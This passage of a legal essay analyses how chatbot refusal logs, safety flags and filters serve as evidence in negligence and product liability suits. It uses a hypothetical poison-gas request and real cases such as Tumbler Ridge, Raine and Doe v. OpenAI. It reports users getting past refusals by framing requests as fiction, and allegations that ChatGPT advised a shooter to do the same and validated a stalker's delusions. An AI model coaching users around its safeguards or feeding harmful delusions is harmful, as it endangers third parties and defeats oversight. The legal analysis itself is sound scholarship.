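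For this, the publishers rely first on Rule 37(b), which covers disobedience of court orders and does not require an intent to deprive. An explicit preservation order is therefore very valuable to a plaintiff. The publishers also invoke the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. That argument looks weaker for lost data, because the drafters of Rule 37(e) wrote in their official note that the rule bars courts from relying on inherent power to decide when such measures are available.

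For Adler, much would depend on timing. Suppose the developer automatically deletes filter entries after 30 days. If her lawyer first writes on day 45, the developer has probably done nothing wrong, unless it should have expected a lawsuit earlier, for instance because the employee who closed Cole's account on Saturday had read about the poisoning. If the letter arrives on day 10 and nobody turns off the automatic deletion, she has a good case for a curative measure, but she still wouldn't get an adverse inference without evidence that someone let the deletion run on purpose. If Cole's phone still holds the chat, the developer could argue that this copy replaces what it lost. State courts have their own rules, and some favor plaintiffs more, as cases about missing medical charts show.

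### A genuine entry can still be wrong

Once Adler has the records, she or the developer must get them admitted. The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in federal courts, and most states have similar rules.

The first requirement is authentication. Under Rule 901, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. For computer records, this can be testimony describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. The threshold is low, and admitting the item does not mean the judge has found it reliable. Adler would seldom have difficulty here, because courts commonly accept a document as authentic when a company has produced it from its own files and the other side uses it against the company.

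Since 2017, two further rules have let a party use a written certificate in place of a live witness if the other side gets notice and a fair chance to challenge it. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system. A qualified engineer could certify how the filter wrote the 21:16 entry and that the process gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which the certifier usually verifies by comparing hashes of the original and the copy. Kamimura's signing scheme would make both certificates easier to write.

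Like a signature, though, a certificate would not settle whether the entry is true, and even an unaltered record can mislead a court. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, relying on figures from its Horizon accounting software. In 2019, a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust".

### Does a filter make statements?

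Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it, though there are many exceptions. The federal rules define a statement as something that a person asserts, so output that a machine generates without human input is usually not hearsay.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2015, the defendant said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The government offered a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The court held that the marker was not hearsay if the program had placed it automatically, but would have been if a person had placed and labelled it by hand. The court treated doubts about whether the program worked properly as a matter for authentication.

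The time and request number in the 21:16 block resemble the automatic marker. The harm category is less clear, since people chose the categories and trained the filter to apply them, but most judges would probably still call it machine output. A DENY entry in Kamimura's format is closer to a human assertion, because Kamimura describes it as the developer's claim to have refused. The reviewer's notes from Saturday are plainly a person's statements.

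Cole's messages are a person's statements too, but Adler doesn't need to prove that anything he wrote was true. She would offer his request for a poisonous gas to show what the developer's system received and what the developer could have known, and evidence offered for those purposes is not hearsay. The developer could likewise use his line about writing a thriller to show that the model was responding to a cover story.

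### Litigating or railroading

If part of a refusal record is hearsay, the developer would turn to the business records exception in Rule 803(6). Someone with knowledge of the event, or someone who got the information from such a person, must have made the record at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A witness or a certificate can establish that the record meets these conditions. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source, or the way the business prepared it, makes it untrustworthy.

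The obvious challenge comes from *Palmer v. Hoffman*, a 1943 Supreme Court case. A train hit a car at a crossing in Massachusetts. Two days later, the engineer who had been driving the train gave a statement to a railroad manager and a state official. He died before the trial, and the railroad tried to use his statement in its defence as a business record.

The Court refused. It reasoned that railroads may take statements after every accident, but the statements are not part of running a railroad in the way that payrolls and bills of lading are. The statements' main use was "in litigating, not in railroading". If a company could make any document a business record by producing such documents regularly, it could manufacture its own evidence. The appeals court had more bluntly described the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent".

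A court might also exclude a log that a developer built mainly to win lawsuits. Adler's lawyers would point out that the model can refuse a request without anyone signing anything, and that the name of Kamimura's "evidence pack" suggests a log made for disputes. If emails showed that the legal department had designed the log and that no engineer ever looked at it, *Palmer* would give the court a serious reason to exclude it.

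Even so, I think the developer would usually win this argument about the automatic entries. The engineer spoke after the crash, when he knew what was at stake and might have been to blame. The filter writes an entry for every request it blocks, and it wrote this one on Monday, four days before anyone was hurt. Courts have also read *Palmer* fairly narrowly. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), a federal appeals court admitted a railroad's own accident reports because federal regulators required them, the railroad used them to run its business, and the employees who wrote them had not been involved in the accident. A developer that uses its refusal log to tune filters and investigate abuse can make a similar case. The reviewer's notes from Saturday are much easier to challenge, especially if the reviewer already knew about Adler.

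Trying to keep a record secret can also make it harder to use as evidence. American law protects work product, which is material a party prepares in anticipation of litigation, from most discovery. A developer that calls its filter tests work product has largely conceded that it didn't make them in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI could face this problem. Its witness testified that members of the legal team worked on Project Giraffe, and the News Plaintiffs say OpenAI's list of privileged documents describes one item, which they had to redact, as prepared at the direction of its outside lawyers.

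Involving lawyers does not guarantee secrecy. Law360 reports that in November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share internal messages about deleted training datasets, rejecting the company's claim of privilege. Refusal records also lack statutory limits on their use like those Congress has placed on cockpit recordings.

Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, an English civil court cannot exclude a self-serving log merely because it is hearsay, and a certificate from a company officer is enough to show that the log belongs to the company's records. The developer's motive for keeping the log would instead affect how much weight the judge gave it.

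### The same record from the other side

*Palmer* matters much less when the plaintiff offers the record. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent uses it, and the same is true of statements employees make about their work while employed. The rule applies regardless of whether the statement is reliable or why the company made it. The company cannot object that it was unable to cross-examine the speaker, because the statement is its own. The company cannot use the rule to offer its own statements.

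| Record | If Adler offers it | If the developer offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter block at 21:16 | Admissible as machine output or as the developer's own statement | Admissible as machine output. If the judge treats it as the developer's claim, it must qualify as a business record |
| Safety flag at 21:31 | The same, and useful for showing notice | The same conditions as the block, though the developer has little reason to want it |
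| Reviewer's notes from Saturday | Admissible as an employee's statement about their work | Hearsay, with a serious *Palmer* objection |
| Summary of the filter's success, written for the lawsuit | Admissible against the developer if it contains anything useful | Hearsay. An expert or employee would probably have to testify about the data |

The difference is largest for records that people write and smallest for entries that software creates. Adding more of its own explanations to a refusal record makes the record harder for a developer to use as evidence but has little effect on Adler's ability to use it.

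The developer has some protection against selective quotation. If Adler shows the jury only the answer at 21:31, Rule 106 lets the developer require her to introduce the rest of the conversation when fairness calls for it. Since 2023, the developer has been able to do this even over a hearsay objection. The jury would then see the two refusals, although Adler would probably want to show them anyway.

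### Usual practice and later repairs

A developer that has lost an entry might try to prove what happened by showing what normally happens. Rule 406 allows evidence of an organisation's routine practice to show that it followed the practice on a particular occasion. An engineer could testify that every message passes through the filter before it reaches the model, and the jury could infer that Cole's did too. This works best for fixed steps in the software and badly for the model's own refusals, because Cole got two refusals and an answer to much the same question within seventeen minutes. Judges want to see a practice regular enough to be nearly automatic, and a count of refusals does not show that without the number of similar requests the model answered.

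Rule 407 limits the use of later safety improvements as evidence. If the developer changes its filter the week after Adler's injury to take into account earlier refusals in the same chat, she cannot use the change to prove that the developer was negligent or that the product was defective. Companies might hesitate to fix things if every repair could be used to prove fault. She can use the change for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the developer disputes this, or contradicting a witness who says the old filter was as safe as it could be.

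Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury. If the developer had improved the filter on Wednesday, two days before the gas reached Adler, the rule would not have excluded evidence of the change. The rule also does not clearly cover the investigation that leads to a repair. Several federal appeals courts have treated reports and tests made after an accident as separate from the repair, so an internal study of why the filter missed the thriller story could be admissible even if the resulting fix was not. The closure of Cole's account on Saturday is a borderline case because it came after the injury, but Adler could offer the reviewer's notes to show what the developer already had in its files on Monday.

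### A proposed rule for machine-generated evidence

None of these rules requires a court to test whether a filter's classifications are reliable before the jury sees them. A proposed Rule 707 would require such a test in some cases. A committee of the federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed on 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force and, on the ordinary timetable, could not take effect before December 2027 even if it received every remaining approval.

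The published draft applies to machine output that a party offers without an expert witness, if a person giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. The output would have to meet Rule 702's test for human experts, so the party offering it would have to show that it more likely than not helps the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

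A timestamp would probably not need that treatment, because reading one takes no expertise, but a risk score might. If the developer offered its system's low score for the 21:31 request as proof that the risk really was low, it would have to show that the scoring method was reliable. Adler could offer a high score without showing this if she used it only to prove that the developer had received a warning.

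## How do refusals and safety flags count in a negligence case?

Once a judge has admitted the records, Adler has to connect them to the elements of negligence, as lawyers are already doing in real cases. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) counts more than 30 American lawsuits filed before September 2026 over harm involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's developer owes a duty of care to the people its users hurt, so both sides rely on older cases about therapists, radio stations and phone makers.

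### Duty depends on what the developer did

American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from third parties, but it does require them to take care that their own conduct doesn't endanger others, which can include danger from what someone else will foreseeably do in response. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to catch up with a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court held that the station owed that driver a duty of care because its own broadcasts had created the risk.

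If the chatbot had refused all three of Cole's requests, Adler could complain only that the developer failed to warn her or call the police. She would probably lose that claim, because it faults the developer only for failing to help. Because the chatbot answered at 21:31, she can argue that the developer's own product gave Cole what he needed. The refusals therefore help the developer argue that it owed her no duty only if no answer follows them.

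Even with the answer, she might not establish a duty. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's FaceTime video app hit a family's car and killed a child. Apple knew about the danger and had patented a way of locking drivers out of such apps, but had not used it. A California appeals court still found no duty, partly because the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote.

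The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, was more receptive to the plaintiff, the teenager's mother. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the mother's claims go forward. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from the mother's lawyers, called the decision "truly historic". The judge decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review her decision.

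### The therapist who knew

Adler's other basis for a duty is a special relationship, which can require one person to protect someone else from a third party. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and let him go, and the psychologist's superior told staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

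California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty came from the therapist's relationship with the patient. The campus police had also heard about the threat, but they had no such relationship with Poddar, the patient, or Tarasoff, the woman he killed, so they had no duty to warn her. A developer that has only a safety flag is closer to the police's position than to the therapist's.

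Later law has narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender killed a child in his neighbourhood within a day of his release, as he had said he would. The same court found no duty to warn because he had threatened no identifiable child. California's legislature has since limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police.

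Not every confidant counts as a therapist, either. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a young man had killed himself after counselling from pastors who knew he was suicidal, and the court held that they had no duty to refer him to a professional. But California's courts do sometimes recognise new special relationships. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. A plaintiff could argue that a company has similar control if it watches for dangerous users and can cut them off. But even a court that treated the developer like a therapist would probably find that the developer had nobody to warn, because Cole never mentioned Adler in his chat.

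### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to call the police

The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting test how far a defendant's knowledge can support a negligence claim when no special relationship is obvious. On 10 February 2026, a former ChatGPT user killed eight people in the small Canadian town and injured dozens more before taking her own life. Victims and their families brought seven suits in April. Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September, for a total of 37 claims according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The province of British Columbia then sued as well.

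In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the shooter's account after she described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Bot Mutiny, staff debated whether to tell the police and decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. She later opened a second one. The plaintiffs allege that not telling the police was a "conscious decision", in the words of Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Bond (2026) reports for NPR that the plaintiffs in the September suits blame OpenAI's global affairs team for the rejection. OpenAI denies the claims.

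The Tumbler Ridge reviews are much stronger evidence of notice than anything Adler has. No employee had read Cole's chat when the model answered him. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees reviewed the conversations, and the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job. OpenAI can argue that it failed to predict a shooting eight months later, but it can't plausibly argue that it had never noticed the user. By contrast, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

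OpenAI has therefore focused much of its defense on duty, telling the court that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a readily identifiable person. The plaintiffs can answer without relying on *Tarasoff* that ChatGPT itself contributed to the violence. The court documents allege that it wrote violent stories for the shooter, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) relays a magazine's report that ChatGPT also advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction. If that is true, ChatGPT suggested the approach that Cole thought of himself.

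OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively and cites 1,800 refusals and 500 suggestions to seek professional help. For negligence, the number of refusals matters less than what ChatGPT said when it didn't refuse. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's defence does not necessarily deny the chatbot's conduct. The refusals are more useful against the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooter, because that claim requires knowing assistance and repeated refusals suggest that OpenAI was not a willing accomplice.

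Another dispute is over OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, which OpenAI has said the account did not meet in 2025. In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI said that the test, an imminent and credible risk to others, is flexible because a user planning violence may never discuss the target, means and timing in a chat. A company can be negligent even if it follows its own rule, because the rule itself may be careless, and breaking the rule gives the plaintiff an argument for breach. Because the statement came after the shooting, Rule 407 would probably stop the plaintiffs from using any change in the test to prove negligence.

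OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has apologised in a local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The apology shows regret, but a judge decides as a matter of law whether the company owed the victims a duty.

No ruling on duty in these cases appears to be public. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. A less redacted version of its later motion became public on 7 December. OpenAI has also argued forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets a court send a case to a more suitable court elsewhere. If that argument succeeds, a Canadian judge may decide the question of duty.

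On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley sided with the plaintiffs and refused to seal the chats quoted in their complaints, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed narrow redactions for weapons guidance and living third parties. The two sides must still negotiate over the complete logs. OpenAI wants the public to know its refusal count, and the published excerpts will let outsiders compare that count with some of ChatGPT's answers.

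### Can refusing create a duty?

Refusing a request satisfies any duty the developer had not to answer it, but not any duty the developer may have to warn. A therapist who refused to help Poddar plan to kill Tarasoff would still have had a duty to protect her.

Could the safeguard itself create a duty that the developer wouldn't otherwise have? Sections 323 and 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary, deal with people who take on a protective task voluntarily and do it carelessly. Section 323 covers harm to the person receiving the service, and section 324A covers physical harm to a third person such as Adler. The defendant must have undertaken a service that it should recognise as necessary for somebody's protection. Under section 324A, Adler would also have to prove at least one of these:

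- The developer's carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The developer had taken over a duty that someone else owed her.
- The harm came about because she, or whoever received the service, relied on it.

The first condition, increased danger, is harder to meet than it looks. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a developer had agreed to install traffic signals at a dangerous junction and had not finished the job when a motorcyclist crashed there. California's Supreme Court found that the delay had not increased the danger, because the junction was no worse than before anyone promised signals. By the same reasoning, a filter that stops Cole twice and misses him once leaves Adler no worse off than she would be without it. The second condition doesn't fit, since nobody else had promised to guard her against Cole's chatbot use. As for reliance, she had never heard of the filter and gave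 up no other precaution because of it.

Refusals alone therefore seem unlikely to create a duty to people like Adler. Promises to particular people are riskier for a developer. For example, OpenAI's parental controls don't show parents their teenager's conversations, but the company may notify them if its system and reviewers detect acute distress. A parent who gets no alert might reasonably check on their teenager less often. If the system had flagged the distress and nobody acted on it, section 323 or 324A would fit that parent's case far better than Adler's.

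English law reaches a similar result. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), officers put up a warning sign at an icy road after an accident, then took it away and left. A man later died in a crash there. The UK Supreme Court held that the police owed him no duty on the facts alleged, because they had not made the road more dangerous than they found it.

### An account banned and then restored

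*Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in a San Francisco state court in April 2026, concerns a safeguard that OpenAI removed after it had worked. The pseudonymous plaintiff says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, set out her account in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), an urgent request for a court order.

According to the application, OpenAI deactivated the man's account around 28 August 2025 for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the decision after what it called a careful review. The next day it restored his access and apologised for the inconvenience. He went on using ChatGPT to produce dozens of pseudo-psychological reports about Doe and sent them to her family, friends and business contacts.

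In November Doe sent OpenAI a notice of abuse that named him and described the reports. The company replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action. She says she heard nothing more. In January 2026 police arrested him on four felony counts, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him mentally incompetent but ordered his release in April because the state had taken too long to move him to a treatment facility.

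Doe asked for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant before it has heard the whole case. She wanted OpenAI to cut off his access, tell her if he tried to return, warn others named in his chats, and preserve his logs and give them to her. Before the hearing, set for 13 April, OpenAI agreed to suspend his accounts and take some steps against new ones. Doe's lawyers objected that OpenAI had suspended him before and then reversed the decision. No ruling on her negligence claim appears to be public.

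Doe has a stronger argument on duty than the Tumbler Ridge families in one respect. She told OpenAI who she was and who was threatening her, so the company can't say that it had no identifiable victim to protect. Her lawyers also argue that OpenAI itself exposed her to the danger by restoring his access and designing a model that validated his delusions. They add a claim for negligent entrustment, which applies when someone supplies a dangerous thing to a person they should know will misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. Restoring a banned account fits this claim unusually well, because the ban is evidence of what the company knew when it gave the account back.

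The reversal may not have been careless, because filters make mistakes and a company that never granted an appeal would punish many innocent users. If OpenAI's file contains a second reviewer's reasons for thinking the weapons flag was wrong, the reversal could look diligent. A weapons flag is also weak evidence of stalking. For these reasons, Doe asked for early access to OpenAI's internal messages about the flag and the reinstatement, which she can't get any other way.

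The promise of appropriate action resembles one in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). A woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee told her the company would deal with them. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. A federal appeals court held that it barred her claim that Yahoo had carelessly handled a task it had taken on, but that she could sue over the promise itself. Doe complains mainly about text that OpenAI's own model wrote, so she has a good argument that Section 230 doesn't apply, though courts have not settled that question.

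### Flags, referrals and foreseeability in *Raine*

Safety flags help plaintiffs most in proving foreseeability, which bears on duty, breach and causation. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. They also allege that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. The Raines say that despite these flags, the system never ended a conversation and no one at OpenAI stepped in.

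OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied causing his death and pointed to what he had told the chatbot about his past, including that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI has also said that he broke its terms by getting around its safeguards.

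OpenAI presents the 100 referrals as repeated attempts to help. The Raines see them as evidence that ChatGPT detected a crisis 100 times and kept the conversation going. OpenAI also cites Adam Raine's history as evidence that the danger came from something other than ChatGPT. But OpenAI learned that history from his chats, so the same messages help the Raines argue that the company had reason to know he was vulnerable.

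The flags concern messages and the referrals concern replies, so a single exchange could add to both totals, and the difference between them doesn't show that ChatGPT ignored 277 warnings. A flag also doesn't always mean a crisis. More than half of these had a score of 50% or lower, and a jury can't tell how alarming they were without knowing how many harmless conversations get the same scores. The rise over four months is better evidence of notice because it compares Adam's messages with his own earlier ones. The Raines also allege that the system gave the last photograph he sent a self-harm score of zero. That supports their claim that the safeguard was poor, but it weakens the claim that OpenAI had a warning at that moment.

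The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules. They say OpenAI had earlier instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 instructed it not to end such conversations. If so, OpenAI gave up a safeguard it already had. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a flat refusal may leave a desperate person alone. Unlike a request for poisonous gas, a message about suicide may deserve a careful answer more than a refusal, so a low number of refusals isn't in itself evidence of carelessness.

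No ruling on OpenAI's duty or breach in *Raine* appears to be public as of early December 2026. But in April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, commented on what counts as notice when he declined to pause another wrongful death case against OpenAI while state courts handled related ones. The Daily Journal reports his reasoning that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He did not rule on liability. If other judges accept the point, the category on a flag will matter a good deal. Cole's remark that he hadn't slept for days would be weak notice of danger to his neighbour, while the block at 21:16, in a category for serious harm to others, would be much stronger.

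### Why two refusals can make an answer look worse

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the loss it would be expected to prevent:

> B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Juries rarely calculate anything, but the formula helps explain the effect of Cole's refusals. As an example with invented figures, suppose the precaution is to decline the request for a realistic thriller scene or hold it for a closer check. This costs $20 on average, mostly in lost value to genuine novelists, and would prevent an injury worth $2 million.

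| Who asks for the scene | Chance that an answer leads to the injury | P × L | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with no earlier refusals | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2 | $20 |
| A user refused twice in the past 17 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | $200 | $20 |

It is reasonable to answer the first user and careless to answer the second, even if their requests are identical. If Cole had opened with the thriller, the developer could say that nobody could have told him apart from a novelist. The two refusals take away that defence. They also show that the system could detect the dangerous request, and at 21:31 it only needed to take account of the previous seventeen minutes. That makes it harder for the developer to argue that it couldn't have built a better safeguard.

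The developer would dispute the probability. Perhaps nearly everyone who rephrases a refused request is a student or a frustrated writer, in which case two refusals raise the danger only slightly. Testing this would require records from many users, showing how often users rephrased refused requests and how often reviewers later found a real threat. Adler would ask for those records in discovery. If the developer had never looked at them, she could argue that a careful company would have.

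Some jurors will also give the developer credit for trying. Cole lied, and the refusals prove he knew the system had refused to help him. A judge might be reluctant to hold a safeguard that worked twice against the company that built it, when a rival without one would have no refusals on record. But that rival would have answered Cole at 21:14, and Adler could attack it for having no safeguard. A mix of refusals and answers is probably the worst record for a defendant on foreseeability, though an unbroken series of answers to plainly dangerous requests may be the worst on breach.

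Adler also has to show that the answer at 21:31 gave Cole substantially what the system had withheld earlier. A chatbot acts consistently if it refuses instructions for making a gas and then explains how to ventilate a garage. Adler needs the text of the chat to show which happened, because the number of refusals would be the same in both cases.

### Causation and what would have happened otherwise

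Cole's repeated requests give Adler some support on causation, especially since Cole stopped asking once he got an answer. The developer would reply that someone so persistent would have found the instructions elsewhere, perhaps through a search engine or another company's model. Cole's browsing history between Monday and Friday could settle the question, but it isn't in the refusal log.

OpenAI is making a related argument about Tumbler Ridge. The plaintiffs say updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for the shooter to get violent content. OpenAI answers that, after a series of cautious replies, she complained about the newer version and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to the motion described by Bot Mutiny. If she did move elsewhere, OpenAI has some evidence that its safeguards worked and that ChatGPT mattered less to her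 by February. But the drop doesn't change what happened in her earlier conversations, and the later ones could still include something important.

A claim about failing to call the police depends on more guesses. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have to show that the police would probably have acted on a report in June 2025, and that their action would have prevented the attack the following February. In Adler's case, the injury came four days after the flag. A prompt review on Tuesday could have led to a ban, but Cole would still have remembered what he had read. Only a warning to the police, or to someone else who could stop him, might have helped.

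The developer's last argument is that Cole's crime was a superseding cause, an intervening act so independent that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Courts traditionally treated suicide the same way, although many now make exceptions. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*, however, a third person's act doesn't relieve the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a guard who leaves a prison gate open is still responsible if prisoners escape. The category on the 21:16 block helps Adler because it shows that the developer built the filter to stop people from doing what Cole did.

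If the developer is liable, its refusals may still reduce what it pays. Many states let a jury divide responsibility between a careless defendant and a deliberate wrongdoer, and Cole's lie at 21:31 would justify giving him a large share. The records also affect punitive damages. In California, these require clear and convincing evidence of something worse than negligence, such as a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Two refusals and an automated flag that nobody had read would be weak evidence of that. Records showing that staff read the chats and recommended calling the police, but their superiors rejected the recommendation, as British Columbia alleges, would be much stronger evidence.

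## How do they count in a product liability case?

A product liability case turns on whether the chatbot was defective, so the developer can lose even if everyone who worked on it took care. This removes some of Adler's worst problems. California's Supreme Court held in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969) that a bystander can sue over a defective car just as its driver can, so Adler would not need a special relationship with the developer. Records of how the system handled Cole's requests also become better evidence than the reviewer's thoughts about his account on Saturday, which reveal little about whether the filter's design was safe on Monday.

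### Two ways to judge a design

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes California's two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ayanian notes that the plaintiffs in *Raine* use this test against ChatGPT. The test suits simple failures, such as a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight, an example California's Supreme Court gave in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). The court held that jurors may use the test only where they know from everyday experience how safe the product should be.

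It is debatable whether people have settled expectations of a chatbot. Someone who has seen one refuse to discuss poisons will probably expect it to keep refusing, so a long record of refusals could raise the standard the product has to meet. The developer would answer that ordinary users also know chatbots are inconsistent.

Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, the jury decides whether a design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. The *Restatement (Third)* requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer design that the maker should have used. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once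 the plaintiff proves that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

That rule affects which side is hurt when records are missing. In a state that follows the *Restatement*, Adler might be unable to prove that her alternative would have worked, while in California the developer might be unable to prove that its own design was worth the danger.

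### Evidence that refusing was feasible

Plaintiffs often have to pay an expert to design a safer version of the product, but the developer of the system Cole used has already built much of the version Adler needs. The system declined Cole's request at 21:14 and 21:16, so Adler can argue that it was able to decline at 21:31 and that the developer chose a design in which it didn't. Her alternative design could be a modest change that gives the filter any refusals from the past hour of the same chat and makes it stricter after two.

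A developer might also refuse a request in its product for schools but answer it in its consumer app, or refuse it in the first message but not the fortieth. In each case the refusal is evidence that a safer design existed. In a related claim, the parents of Zane Shamblin, a ChatGPT user, allege in their suit over his death that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users "rather than refuse or disengage" (McGuireWoods, 2025).

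These plaintiffs could also ask why OpenAI's training did not work as well on conversations about suicide as the company says it did on requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI could reasonably answer that software can compare an output with a list of known passages, but nobody has a list of every way a person might describe a crisis.

Later improvements can also help a plaintiff, depending on the court. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would stop Adler from using a later improvement to prove a defect, but California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's similar rule does not apply to strict liability claims. In a California state court, the Raines could therefore try to tell the jury about the router for sensitive conversations that OpenAI described in 2025, after their son's death.

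Language models make this argument harder. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that no particular piece of programming produces a particular answer, which makes it hard to identify the feature that an alternative design would change. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why a generative system makes its choices. Adler would therefore do better to challenge the software around the model. Engineers decide which messages the filter checks and what happens after a block, and they can change both without understanding why Cole's story about a thriller worked on the model.

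The developer would reply that two refusals prove only that the system could refuse those two messages. A chatbot may decline a request nine times and answer it on the tenth, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a design would work reliably for millions of people. Adler would need to test her alternative design on a large sample of real conversations, including harmless ones.

Stricter refusal also has drawbacks that count under the risk-utility test. Nurses, chemistry teachers and novelists have good reasons to ask about poisonous gases. Adler's rule would also compound the filter's mistakes, because a user wrongly blocked twice would face a stricter filter for the next hour.

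### One thousand answers

Aggregate records could help a jury compare these risks and costs. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a developer's records show its system refused 99.9% of one million harmful requests in a year and answered the other 1,000. Both sides would use these records, with the developer citing the refusal rate and Adler citing the 1,000 answered requests.

Neither number shows whether the design is defective, because the test compares it with an alternative. Suppose the service also received a billion harmless requests, and that a stricter filter would have halved the harmful answers but doubled the needless refusals:

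| | Current filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, out of 1 million | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 1 billion | 1 million | 2 million |

The stricter filter prevents 500 harmful answers but causes a million more needless refusals. If one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to an injury that causes a $2 million loss, the 500 answers would cause an expected loss of $1 million. The stricter filter is worth having if a needless refusal costs the user less than $1 on average. If it costs more, the developer has a good defence for not using the stricter filter.

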